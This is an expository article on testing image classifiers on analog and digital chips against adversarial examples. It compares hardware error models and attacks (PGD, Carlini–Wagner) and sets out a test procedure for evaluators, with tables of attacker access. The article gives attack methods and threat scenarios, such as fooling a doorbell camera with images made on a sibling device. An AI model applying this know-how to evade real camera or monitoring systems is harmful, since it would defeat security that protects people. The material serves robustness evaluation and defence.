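# Testing a neural network on a chip against attackers who hold the original model, the retrained digital model or the retrained chip

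## How a network changes when it is put on a chip, and how it is attacked

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the labels correct. Training usually happens on large computers that store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. A doorbell camera doesn't have the power or memory to run the network in this form, so its maker moves the trained network onto a small, efficient chip. The chip's calculations differ slightly from those of the original software.

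That difference matters for security because an attacker can often make an image classifier return the wrong label by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. The strongest attacks usually need "white-box" access, which loosely means having the network and being able to do calculations on it. For a network on a chip, this could mean having the original software model, the weights as they stand on the device after retraining, or a working chip. A chip may resist an attacker with one of these but not an attacker with another. Measuring this takes some knowledge of how chips differ from software, and they differ most when they compute with analog currents.

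### Multiplying inside the memory

In an ordinary processor the weights sit in memory and travel to a separate arithmetic unit whenever the network runs, which costs time and energy. Compute-in-memory hardware does the multiplication where the weights are. Its core is a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. The conductance of each cell, meaning how much current it passes per volt, represents one weight. To multiply, the chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows. By Ohm's law each cell passes a current equal to its row's voltage times its own conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law the currents that meet on a column wire add up. Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, write the current in column $j$ as

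$$I_j=\sum_i V_i\,G_{ij}$$

where $V_i$ is the voltage on row $i$ and $G_{ij}$ is the conductance of the cell where row $i$ meets column $j$. (NVM is non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.) An analog-to-digital converter at the end of the column turns the current into an integer, and digital circuits do the rest of the layer.

Suppose the two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The cells in the first column have conductances of 20 and 10 microsiemens, and those in the second have conductances of 5 and 15. The first column carries 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.0 microamperes, and the second carries 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5. If the converters have a step size of 0.5 microamperes, the chip outputs 10 and 5. Real arrays are much bigger, often 256 by 256 cells, and they use a pair of cells for each weight because a conductance cannot be negative.

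Several things can go wrong in producing those two integers, and the table shows each one separately. The sizes are illustrative, except for drift, which follows a measured law.

| What goes wrong | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Programming error: the 20-microsiemens cell ends up at 18.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Converter offset: the second converter reads 0.3 microamperes too high | 10 | 6 |
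| Wire resistance: only 0.08 of the 0.1 volts reaches the second row's cells | 10 | 4 |
| Read noise, first run (+0.3 and −0.1 microamperes) | 11 | 5 |
| Read noise, second run (−0.1 and +0.3 microamperes) | 10 | 6 |
| Drift: an hour after programming, every cell has lost 23% | 8 | 4 |

### Static variation and recurrent noise

Converter offset comes from comparators, small circuits that decide whether a current lies above or below a reference level. Manufacturing leaves each one slightly different. In *Mitigating Adversarial Attack for Compute-in-Memory Accelerator Utilizing On-chip Finetune*, Huang, Jiang and Yu (2021) ran 1,000 circuit simulations of a 5-bit converter and found more wrong decisions at large currents than at small ones. A 5-bit flash converter has 31 comparators, one for each level, and their separate errors can partly cancel. A successive-approximation converter reuses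 a single comparator, so every level shifts in the same direction and the total error is larger.

Programming error is the difference between a cell's target conductance and its actual conductance after the chip writes a weight to it. In *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023) simulated arrays of phase-change memory, which uses a material whose conductance depends on how much of it has crystallised. They fitted the simulation to measurements on real devices. In that fit, the standard deviation of the error is 0.26 microsiemens for a cell with a target of zero and about 1.06 microsiemens for a cell at maximum conductance.

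Programming errors and converter offsets are both static variation, meaning errors that arise when a chip is manufactured or programmed, differ from chip to chip, and repeat at every run. Rewriting the chip produces a new set of programming errors but leaves the converter offsets unchanged.

Recurrent noise is random error that changes with each run. The conductance of a phase-change cell fluctuates, and the amplifiers at the end of each column add more noise. An image close to the border between two classes can therefore get different labels on different runs, even without an attack.

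Wire resistance fits neither description neatly. The more current the other cells draw, the less voltage is left for a given cell, so the error depends on the whole input. Roy and colleagues explain that the error is larger in large arrays and smaller when the cells have high resistance. The same input produces the same voltage drop each time, so Rasch and colleagues calculate it from the inputs and weights. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on a physical phase-change chip. Its simulated version of the chip includes the effect of wire resistance in random output noise, because the effect is small on that chip. Such choices matter when comparing simulated chips, because an attacker can learn a repeatable error but can only average over a random one.

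Rasch and colleagues put most of these effects into one expression. Slightly simplified, the output of column $i$ before conversion is

$$\tilde y_i=\sigma_{\text{out}}\,\xi_i+\Delta_i(x)+\sum_j\left(\tilde w_{ij}+\sigma_{w}\,\xi_{ij}\right)x_j$$

Here $x_j$ are the inputs, $\tilde w_{ij}$ is the weight as stored in the cell, including programming error, and $\Delta_i(x)$ is the loss in the wires. The $\xi$ terms represent recurrent noise. They are random numbers that the simulation draws afresh for every multiplication, and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_w$ set their size. This standard model leaves out differences between converters. Huang and colleagues instead simulated converter offset and left out programming error, arguing that checking and rewriting each cell can reduce it. Because the two simulations include different errors, a robustness figure from one need not hold for the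 other.

Drift also sits inside $\tilde w_{ij}$. Phase-change cells lose conductance after programming, roughly as

$$g(t)=g_0\left(\frac{t+t_0}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

with $t_0$ equal to 20 seconds and $\nu$ about 0.05 for the most conductive cells. That works out at a 23% loss in the first hour and about half in a year. The chip can correct the average loss by running a few known inputs and rescaling its outputs. The exponent varies from cell to cell, however, and a single rescaling leaves those differences in place. Two runs a second apart share practically the same drift and two runs a month apart do not, so a test result on such a chip means little without the time since programming.

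A network that moves onto this hardware without preparation loses accuracy. Rasch and colleagues simulated this with ResNet-32, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network mislabelled 5.80% of images in software, 12.25% one second after programming and 18.49% after a simulated year. Roy and colleagues tested a related network on the least ideal of their three simulated crossbars, and its accuracy fell from 92.44% to 88.34%. Newer networks have the same problem. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog Foundation Models* that off-the-shelf large language models perform worse on analog hardware than they would with 4-bit digital arithmetic.

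### Retraining for one chip, or for all of them

Huang and colleagues recover the lost accuracy by retraining the network separately for each chip. They load the original weights onto the chip and run a batch of training images through it, so that the chip's offsets affect the outputs. Software compares those outputs with the correct labels, calculates in floating point how each weight should change, and loads the new weights onto the chip before the next batch. The forward pass runs on the chip because only that step captures the chip's errors, while the backward calculation runs in software because chips built to run networks generally lack the circuits for it. One pass through the 50,000 training images, in 250 batches of 200, was enough to bring VGG-8 back to between 89.39% and 91.46% accuracy, depending on the converter. VGG-8 is an eight-layer classifier with about 92% accuracy in software.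 These chips were also simulated, with offsets drawn from the distribution that the circuit simulations gave.

In the two-by-two example, the second converter reads 0.3 microamperes too high and returns 6 instead of 5. Retraining corrects this by lowering the 15-microsiemens cell to 12, which reduces the current to 2.2 microamperes. The faulty converter reads that as 2.5, and the output is 5 again. (A different input would need a different correction, so in practice retraining finds weights that do well on average.) Ordinary software has no offset, so with the new weights it computes a sum of 2.2 and rounds the output to 4 instead of 5. A sibling chip, one of the same design, might have a converter that reads 0.3 too low, and retraining would then raise the same cell to 18. Each chip's retrained weights therefore differ from those of the original model and of every sibling, and they work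 properly only with that chip's errors.

Rasch and colleagues argue that preparing each chip individually in this way would take too long and cost too much for widespread use. They prefer hardware-aware training, which is done once for a whole family of chips. Software adds typical random errors during training, and the network learns weights that tolerate them. For ResNet-32 this cut the error rate to 6.73% after one second and 8.55% after a year. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2020), Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues had earlier used similar training to move networks of this kind onto phase-change memory without appreciable loss. Lammie and colleagues also used hardware-aware training, with some calibration after loading, and their physical chip reached 84.31% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about four points below the original software network.

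Whether chips are trained as a family or retrained individually affects what an attacker gains from one device. With family-wide training, sibling chips start from the same intended weights and differ mainly in their analog errors. Per-chip retraining also makes their weights differ. Results from the two approaches are not interchangeable, even though papers call both "retrained".

### Digital chips

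Digital chips have none of these currents. They change a network mainly through quantisation, which rounds each weight to a small integer times a shared step size. With a step of 0.01, the chip stores a weight of 0.237 as the integer 24, which stands for 0.24. Eight bits allow 256 integers. Networks can often use as few as two to four bits if training includes the rounding, and Lammie and colleagues compared their analog chip with a simulated digital chip that had 4-bit weights. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) studied 8-bit networks on commercial microcontrollers, the sort used in smart doorbells and parking monitors.

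Rounding is the same on every unit and in every run, so a digital device normally has no static variation or recurrent noise. An image that fools one unit should therefore fool every other unit running the same software. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that an attacker who copies the model once could design a sticker that works against the whole product line.

Rounding does interfere with the strongest attacks, which follow the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as each pixel changes. Rounding turns a smooth curve into a staircase. The gradient is zero on the flat part of each step and undefined at the jump, so an attack that relies on exact gradients gets no information about how to change the pixels. This is one form of gradient masking, which can make a network look safer than it is.

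### Adversarial examples and access

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it, while a person would still give it the original label. Let $C(x)$ be the label the network gives to image $x$, and let $y$ be the correct label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for a changed image $x'$, close to $x$, with $C(x')\neq y$. In a targeted attack, $C(x')$ must equal a specific wrong label.

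*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses three measures of how close an altered image is to the original. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that changed, $L_2$ is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. Many studies set a limit $\varepsilon$ on the $L_\infty$ distance. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under the limit of 8/255 in the experiments of Huckelberry and colleagues, no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. Roy and colleagues used limits as low as 1/255.

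NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the network's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. A gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. A black-box attacker often trains a surrogate model to imitate the target, attacks the surrogate with white-box methods, and tries the resulting images on the target. Transfer means using an adversarial example against a model or chip other than the one used to make it.

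These definitions depend on what counts as "the system." One of the attackers that Roy and colleagues call white-box knows every weight but does not know about the crossbar, and therefore calculates as if the hardware were exactly digital. Under NIST's definition, this attacker is gray-box. A failed attack of this kind is weak evidence that the chip would withstand someone with full knowledge of it.

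### Two attacks

Roy, Lammie, Huckelberry and their colleagues all use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack that works from gradients alone. It changes the image in many small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

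The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the network with weights $\theta$ is about the correct label $y$. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that increases the loss, and sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign. Each pixel moves by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back if its total change falls outside $S$. Suppose a pixel starts at 120 and can change by at most 8 levels, in steps of 2. If its gradient stays positive, it goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes only one large step.

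PGD can start from the image itself or from a random point nearby, and careful testers try several starting points. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They tested ordinary software networks, where the gradient is exact and $\theta$ is the weights. An attacker targeting a chip has to choose which $\theta$ to use, and the original model, the weights from the device and the chip's own behaviour can each give a different gradient.

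PGD searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which Huang and colleagues used, searches for the smallest change that causes an error. It minimises the sum of the distance between the changed image and the original and a penalty that stays positive until the network gives the wrong label the attacker wants. A constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. The attack fails if $c$ is too small, because it barely changes the image, and makes a bigger change than necessary if $c$ is too large. The procedure therefore searches for a small value of $c$ that still works. The attack has versions for all three distances.

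The basic Carlini–Wagner attack makes the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the image ends up only just across the attacked model's border between two classes. If a chip's errors have moved that border slightly, the chip may well classify the same image correctly. Carlini and Wagner included a confidence parameter, $\kappa$, to address this. Raising it pushes the image deeper into the wrong class but requires a larger change, and they recommend such high-confidence examples for testing whether an attack transfers. Minimal Carlini–Wagner images made on another model are therefore a fairly easy test for a chip.

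### Counting the damage

Two measures of an attack's effect are in common use, and they are easy to confuse. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate looks only at inputs that the network classified correctly beforehand, and gives the share of those that it now gets wrong. With $N$ test inputs, of which $M$ were correct before the attack,

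$$\text{accuracy under attack}=\frac{\text{inputs correct after the attack}}{N}$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{inputs correct before and wrong after}}{M}$$

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks on 16 defended models, also divides the success rate of untargeted attacks by $M$, and so do Lammie and colleagues. Here are both measures for two imaginary chips and ten images, assuming that images which were wrong before the attack stay wrong:

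| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Of those, wrong after it | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy under attack | 6/10 = 60% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Attack success rate | 2/8 = 25% | 0/6 = 0% |

Chips A and B are both 60% accurate under attack, but the attack success rate is 25% on chip A and zero on chip B, even though chip B was the worse classifier to begin with. This disagreement comes up constantly when chips are compared with software, because analog errors lower a chip's accuracy before any attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends that any evaluation include accuracy without an attack, which makes it possible to reconcile the two measures. Chip A was 80% accurate without an attack, and 75% of its correct answers stayed correct under attack, which gives 60%.

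Recurrent noise can change an image's label between two runs without any attack, and a single before-and-after comparison would count that change as a success for the attacker. Lammie and colleagues repeated their evaluations on noisy hardware ten times and reported the mean and the spread. They also alternated each adversarial image with its unaltered original, so that drift would affect both about equally.

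## The three attackers and the experiment that separated them

Huang, Jiang and Yu were worried about attackers who have physical access to a product. A company can keep a network on its own servers, but anyone can buy a camera with a chip inside, extract the network and take their time working out adversarial images. As with the microcontrollers, images that fool one camera will fool every other camera with the same model. Huang and colleagues tested whether retraining the network for each chip makes the weights different enough to prevent this.

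### The networks and the simulated chips

Besides VGG-8, Huang and colleagues used DenseNet-40, which has 40 layers with many extra connections between them and is about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 in software. VGG-8 has 2-bit weights, so each weight takes one of four values, while DenseNet-40 has 8-bit weights. Because the networks differ in depth, wiring and precision, a difference between their results can't be attributed to any one of these.

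The chips existed only in simulation. For each converter level, Huang and colleagues calculated the size of the offsets from the share of simulated comparators that made the right decision. For example, a comparator that has to tell a sum of 6 from a sum of 5 uses a reference level of 5.5. Manufacturing offsets this reference, and if it ends up above 6, the converter reads a 6 as a 5. If 84% of the simulated comparators get this right and the offsets follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation must be about 0.5, because 84% of a normal distribution lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean.

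One set of random shifts drawn from these distributions defines one simulated chip. A flash converter gets a separate shift for each comparator, and a successive-approximation converter gets a single shift, which the simulation scales to fit the other levels.

The experiment had four levels of offset, from A (largest) to D (smallest). Levels A and B use successive-approximation converters, and C and D use flash converters. B and D have slightly wider transistors than A and C, which reduces the offset. All the transistors have the minimum length, although designers of analog circuits usually make them two or three times longer to avoid such large variation. Huang and colleagues wanted a range of offsets rather than a good converter, so a commercial chip might well have less offset than level D.

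### Three attacks on the same target

Every attack in the main experiment used the Carlini–Wagner method with the $L_2$ distance. The attacker always made the adversarial images on something other than the target chip, and Huang and colleagues then ran them on the target chip.

An attacker who holds the original model has the trained network as it was before any chip was involved, and attacks it in ordinary software. The target chip started from the same weights, and retraining changed few of them. In *Reliability and Security of Compute-in-Memory Based Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, a dissertation that includes this experiment, Huang (2022) simulated the retraining of VGG-8 with 2-bit weights and found that each batch changed 0.020% of the weights on average. After 250 batches, at most about 5% of the weights can differ from the original.

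**Attacking the retrained digital model.** The attacker reads the retrained weights out of the target chip and loads them into ordinary software. This model lacks the chip's offsets, which the weights compensate for, so it makes more mistakes than the chip even before an attack. The attacker then uses this model to make adversarial images.

An attacker could get a chip's weights without reading its memory or running an image on it. In the retraining procedure that Huang describes, a local computer keeps a second copy of each chip's weights, and the attacker could steal that copy.

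**Attacking a retrained chip.** The attacker has a sibling chip with its own offsets and retrained weights. The attacker runs an image on the sibling chip, uses software to calculate how to change the image, and repeats the process with the changed image. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid attack. The finished images then go to the target chip, which the attacker has never used.

### What the target chip got right

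The table gives accuracy on all test images. The last column shows how well the retrained digital model performed before anyone attacked it.

| Network and offset level | Target chip, no attack | Target chip, images from original model | Target chip, images from retrained digital model | Target chip, images from sibling chip | Retrained digital model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-8, A | 89.39% | 73.95% | 83.43% | 62.10% | 74.75% |
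| VGG-8, B | 90.87% | 75.12% | 78.78% | 64.80% | 83.89% |
| VGG-8, C | 91.36% | 74.10% | 65.73% | 65.10% | 89.31% |
| VGG-8, D | 91.46% | 74.40% | 51.22% | 64.30% | 90.54% |
| DenseNet-40, A | 91.04% | 84.59% | 87.69% | 87.20% | 20.04% |
| DenseNet-40, B | 91.52% | 83.11% | 89.52% | 85.25% | 35.25% |
| DenseNet-40, C | 91.50% | 85.56% | 87.62% | 86.80% | 62.71% |
| DenseNet-40, D | 91.81% | 84.19% | 84.65% | 86.30% | 85.07% |

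The models and chips that the attacker worked on directly did far worse. Accuracy fell to 0.61% for the original VGG-8, to 0.24% or less for the retrained digital models, and to zero for the sibling chips. These results confirm little more than that the attacks ran properly, because the Carlini–Wagner attack sets no firm limit on the size of the change to the input and so should succeed almost every time against an undefended network. Huang and colleagues do not report how large the changes were.

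On attack images made with the original model, VGG-8 keeps 74% to 75% accuracy whether the chip's offsets are large or small. If the offsets were blocking the attack, accuracy should be clearly higher at level A than at level D. The changed weights may matter more, or the images may lie so close to the border between two classes that almost any change to the network would stop them from fooling it. One way to find out would be to retrain the original model for one more pass in software, with no offsets, and test the same images on it. Huang and colleagues report no such test, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the chip from the effect of retraining.

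When the adversarial images come from the retrained digital model, the chip's accuracy depends heavily on its offsets. VGG-8 keeps 83.43% accuracy at level A but only 51.22% at level D, where the offsets are smaller. Smaller offsets make the software copy behave more like the chip, so its adversarial images transfer better. A manufacturer that reduces the offsets by improving its converters therefore also makes stolen weights more useful to an attacker.

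That 51.22% is the target chip's lowest accuracy in the table, but the paper's abstract omits it and reports that VGG-8 and DenseNet-40 keep more than 62% and 85%. Those figures are correct for the attacker whose images come from a sibling chip, but too optimistic as a summary of all three attackers.

DenseNet-40 resists every attack better. Images made with the original model do the most damage at all four levels, though at level D the margin is less than half a point. Huang and colleagues note that DenseNet-40 is more robust but don't explain why. Weight precision could be one reason. When Huang retrained VGG-8 with 8-bit weights, each batch changed 0.142% of them, about seven times as many as with 2-bit weights, although each change can be much smaller. The DenseNet figures for the retrained digital model are also hard to interpret, because at level A this model mislabels 80% of the images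 before the attack, so there may be little accuracy left to lose.

Each entry is a single figure with no spread across chips, so gaps of a point or two could be chance. A second test on VGG-8 tried all three distance measures, though not on the retrained digital model:

| Distance measure | Target chip, images from original model | Target chip, images from sibling chip |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.10% | 90.78% |
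| $L_0$ | 73.54% | 71.3% |
| $L_2$ | 74.23% | 63.4% |
| $L_\infty$ | 73.35% | 70.1% |

With $L_2$, the sibling chip gives a much stronger attack than the original model, but with the other two distances its attack is only slightly stronger. This comparison is rough because the target chip's accuracy before the attack differs between the columns. The main experiment used only $L_2$, so its 10-point gap between the two attackers on VGG-8 may be unusually large.

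Huang and colleagues also say that about 60% accuracy under attack is comparable with earlier software defences. This comparison favours the chip, because researchers normally test a software defence by attacking the defended network itself, whereas the images used here were not made by attacking the chip.

### The attacker who holds the target chip

The name "attack retrained chip" is easy to misread because it refers to an attack on the sibling chip. The 62% to 65% is the target chip's score on the sibling's images. None of the three cases covers an attacker who works on the target chip itself. Huang and colleagues describe all three as white-box attacks, which is true for the model or chip that the attacker works on, but all three are transfer attacks on the target chip.

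The experiment did not test an attacker who holds the target chip, but it strongly hints at the result. The hybrid attack reduced the sibling chip's own accuracy to zero, and the sibling has the same design and went through the same retraining as the target. An attacker who held the target chip could presumably do the same to it. Retraining may protect other chips from attacks developed on a compromised one, but this simulation gives no reason to think that it protects the compromised chip itself. The simulated chips also had no recurrent noise, which made them easier to attack. On a physical chip with such noise, Lammie and colleagues found some remaining robustness even against attackers with full access.

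An attacker may hold the target chip or only a sibling. Someone who wants to get past a neighbour's doorbell camera can buy the same model, which contains a sibling chip. A driver who wants to fool the monitoring camera in their own car has the target chip.

The attacks also differ in how much access to the chip they need. The simplest option is to submit images and read the answers. The hybrid attack needs much more, because the attacker has to calculate gradients for the network on the chip. Lammie and colleagues say that on their chip this requires the inputs to every layer, the weights and the final scores. An attacker can record the layer inputs by probing the signals on their way into the digital-to-analog converters. Programming errors change the weights from their intended values, so the attacker has to infer the actual ones from measurements. Even getting the final scores takes considerable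 knowledge of the hardware. The work is also slow because each step depends on the result of the one before, and if the chip drifts in the meantime, the attacker may have to infer the weights again.

These two distinctions define four kinds of attacker who have a chip. Huang and colleagues tested the kind that measures signals inside a sibling. Lammie and colleagues tested the two kinds that hold the target, one with internal signals and one that uses only the final scores. Neither group tested an attacker who buys a sibling, shows it pictures and uses only the final scores, although this is probably the easiest kind of attacker to become.

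### A table of what the attacker has

The term "white-box" is too vague to distinguish these attackers. An evaluator can instead list what each attacker has and where each item comes from. The table below does this for the attacker with the original model, the attacker with the retrained digital model and the four attackers with a chip. "Software" means the attacker reads the value from a model on an ordinary computer.

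| What the attacker has | Original model | Retrained digital model | Sibling chip, queries only | Sibling chip, internal signals | Target chip, queries only | Target chip, internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Original weights | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Device weights | no | target's | no | sibling's | no | target's |
| Chip errors | no | no | no | sibling's, from measurements | no | target's, from measurements |
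| Labels | software | software | sibling | sibling | target | target |
| Scores | software | software | only if the product shows them | sibling | only if the product shows them | target |
| Internal activations | software | software | no | sibling | no | target |
| Number of queries to a chip | 0 | 0 | state it | state it | state it | state it |

These are minimum entries, and an evaluator should change them to fit the product. For example, if the original model is free to download, every attacker has its weights and architecture. If the chip drifts, the evaluator should also record in the entry for chip errors whether the attacker knows when the chip was programmed. Lammie and colleagues say that an attacker limited to queries can't correct for drift without knowing this.

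Suppose an attacker buys the same model of doorbell camera as a neighbour's, and it reports only "person" or "no person" and classifies two images a second. The attacker gets labels from a sibling chip and almost nothing else, but can make about 345,000 queries in a weekend. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Noise on an analog chip could raise that number, since the attacker might have to submit each image several times. Even so, a limit on queries would have to be very strict to stop this attacker.

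### How two existing schemes compare

Roy and colleagues published a similar table for their simulated crossbars. It records whether the attacker knows the model's weights and can see its scores and internal activations. Usefully, it lists these outputs separately for exact digital hardware and for the analog crossbar. The white-box attacker who doesn't know about the crossbar sees only the digital outputs. The one who knows about it sees the crossbar's outputs and has a model of the crossbar, which "may not match" the target's.

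Roy and colleagues' table lacks some rows needed for a retrained chip. They did not retrain the network for each crossbar, so they needed only one entry for weights, and the table does not distinguish the original model from the retrained digital one. In their experiment, a mismatch means a different design, with another array size or cell resistance, rather than another chip of the same design. Both of their black-box attackers see scores, so the table has no row for an attacker who sees only labels.

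The table also leaves out the number of queries. One of Roy and colleagues' black-box methods, the Square attack, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that increase the loss. They allowed it 1,000 queries against an exact digital version of the CIFAR-10 network but only 30 against the crossbar, because simulating the crossbar was slow. The attacker who knew more about the hardware had far fewer tries, so comparing the two attackers would mix the effect of knowledge with the effect of the query budget.

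The NIST taxonomy covers all kinds of attacks on machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues published the current edition in March 2025. It classifies an attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Making adversarial examples for a finished network is an evasion attack, which requires control over the test inputs. The taxonomy distinguishes score-based black-box attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, from decision-based ones, which use only its final labels. These two types correspond to two rows of the access table.

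The knowledge categories are less useful here. In this taxonomy, a white-box attacker also knows the training data and any defences. Huang and colleagues were testing per-chip retraining as a defence, and none of their attackers knows both the target's weights and its offsets. All three are therefore gray-box attackers, even though they have access to very different things. The taxonomy lists six capabilities, such as control over training data or source code, but possession of a device is not one of them. According to the taxonomy, quantised models on phones and other small devices inherit the original model's weaknesses, and low precision can add more. But it doesn't distinguish a person who has the model from a person who has the device. An evaluator can still give the NIST category, so that others can find and compare the result, and attach the access table.

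### Why the attackers do not form a ladder

An attacker may hold only one of the original model, the retrained digital model and the chip. Someone who buys a chip may have no weights at all. Someone who downloads the original model may never have seen the chip, and a thief who copies retrained weights from the factory's computer may have neither the chip nor the original model. The three therefore can't be ranked as rising levels of access, and we can't assume that a product that withstands an attacker with the chip will withstand the other two.

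Huang and colleagues' results do not follow such a ranking either. For VGG-8 at level A, the sibling chip gives the strongest attack and the retrained digital model the weakest. At level D, the retrained digital model gives the strongest attack and the original model the weakest. For DenseNet-40, the original model gives the strongest attack throughout, even though it contains no information about any chip.

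An attacker who gains more access can still use the attacks they had before, so the extra access cannot make them weaker. For example, someone with both the original VGG-8 and the weights from a level A chip could ignore the weights and attack with images made with the original model, leaving the chip at 73.95% accuracy instead of 83.43%. A test that uses only the retrained digital model would miss this attack and make the better-informed attacker look weaker. The evaluator therefore has to try every attack the access table allows, including those that use only part of the attacker's access.

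## Testing with the original model

The attacker with the original model is the easiest of the three to imitate. An evaluator makes every adversarial image in ordinary software, where the gradients are exact and each step is fast, and needs the chip only to test the finished images. But this test can easily overstate the chip's robustness, because almost any difference between the chip and the software will stop some of the images from working.

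This attacker is realistic when the software model is easier to get than access to the device's internals. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, point out that many embedded products use well-known architectures such as ResNet directly. If a product also uses published weights, anyone can download every weight without knowing how the device stores or rounds them. A company that trains its own model and keeps it private is better protected, since an attacker has to steal or imitate the model.

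Details of the hardware are harder to obtain. Roy and colleagues note that manufacturers may not disclose an analog chip's technology and that outsiders can hardly measure the errors inside it. Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2024), in *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks*, add that memory cells fail in different places on different chips, so finding one chip's faults may require physical access to it. They also give a reason to test before a product ships. Writing new weights to an analog chip often requires specialised equipment, so a recall may be the only way to fix a weakness found later.

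### Making the images and running them

1. Choose the attacks and the sizes of change. PGD covers fixed limits, and Carlini–Wagner with several values of the confidence parameter $\kappa$ covers images at different depths inside the wrong class. The sizes should run from one pixel level up to the point where the original model gets almost nothing right.
2. Make the images on the original model, then round them to whole pixel levels, as the device's input will.
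3. Run the rounded images on the original model. If it still labels many of them correctly, strengthen the attack before going on.
4. Run the same images on the device, several times if it has recurrent noise.
5. Run the unaltered images on the device in the same session.

Checking the attacked images on the original model rules out a weak attack as the reason for a good score. It also lets testers exclude images that didn't fool the original model, so that these don't count towards the device's resistance. For example, if the original model labels 920 of 1,000 images correctly and the attack fools it on 900 of those, the other 20 are excluded. If the device labels 850 of the 900 correctly before the attack and gets 340 of those 850 wrong after it, the attack's transfer rate is 340/850, or 40%.

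### Simulated analog arrays

Roy and colleagues ran this test on three simulated crossbars, against the attacker who knows the weights but not the hardware. They simulated each crossbar's circuits, trained a small neural network to predict its output currents, and used those predictions in place of exact multiplication. The crossbars' outputs deviate from the ideal by 7%, 14% and 26% on average.

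| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Exact arithmetic | 7% array | 14% array | 26% array |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.44% | 90.35% | 90.42% | 88.34% |
| PGD, 1/255 | 19.64% | 17.56% | 46.12% | 54.98% |
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.51% | 0.45% | 8.51% | 17.22% |
| PGD on surrogate models, 4/255 | 18.91% | 17.15% | 26.60% | 30.35% |
| Square attack, 4/255 | 9.29% | 36.47% | 73.79% | 71.18% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 35-point gain in accuracy, from 19.64% to 54.98%, when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 1/255. This is one pixel level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold. When the limit is two levels, a change a person would still struggle to see, accuracy on the same array falls to 17.22%.

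The 7% array gives no protection against PGD and does slightly worse than exact arithmetic. Roy and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects of the array's errors, which cause some misclassifications but also stop some adversarial images from working. On a fairly accurate array, the attack transfers almost intact, and only the extra misclassifications remain. Chip designers work to reduce these errors, so a better product would probably lose the protection the errors provide.

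On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the most error-prone array raised accuracy under the 1/255 attack from 0.40% to 10.30%. It also lowered accuracy without an attack by seven points, and under the 2/255 attack its accuracy was 0.50%, or five images out of 1,000.

Roy and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence, reducing each colour value in the input to 4 bits. A change of one pixel level usually disappears when only 16 values are available. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attacks of size 1/255 was 55.29%, about the same as with the 26% array, and accuracy on unaltered images was higher (89.84%).

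The largest gains in the table are against the Square attack, which uses no gradients. Roy and colleagues conclude that the array must protect the network by changing its classifications, not only by hiding gradients. But the attack stops as soon as the exact digital version mislabels an image, so its images have the same weakness as minimal Carlini–Wagner images. The 64-point gain on the 14% array may therefore be due more to where the attack stopped than to the array.

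All of these attackers use exact arithmetic. When Roy and colleagues instead let the attacker run the simulated array at every step, PGD at 2/255 cut accuracy on the 26% array to 1.87%.

### Networks trained to resist attacks or faults

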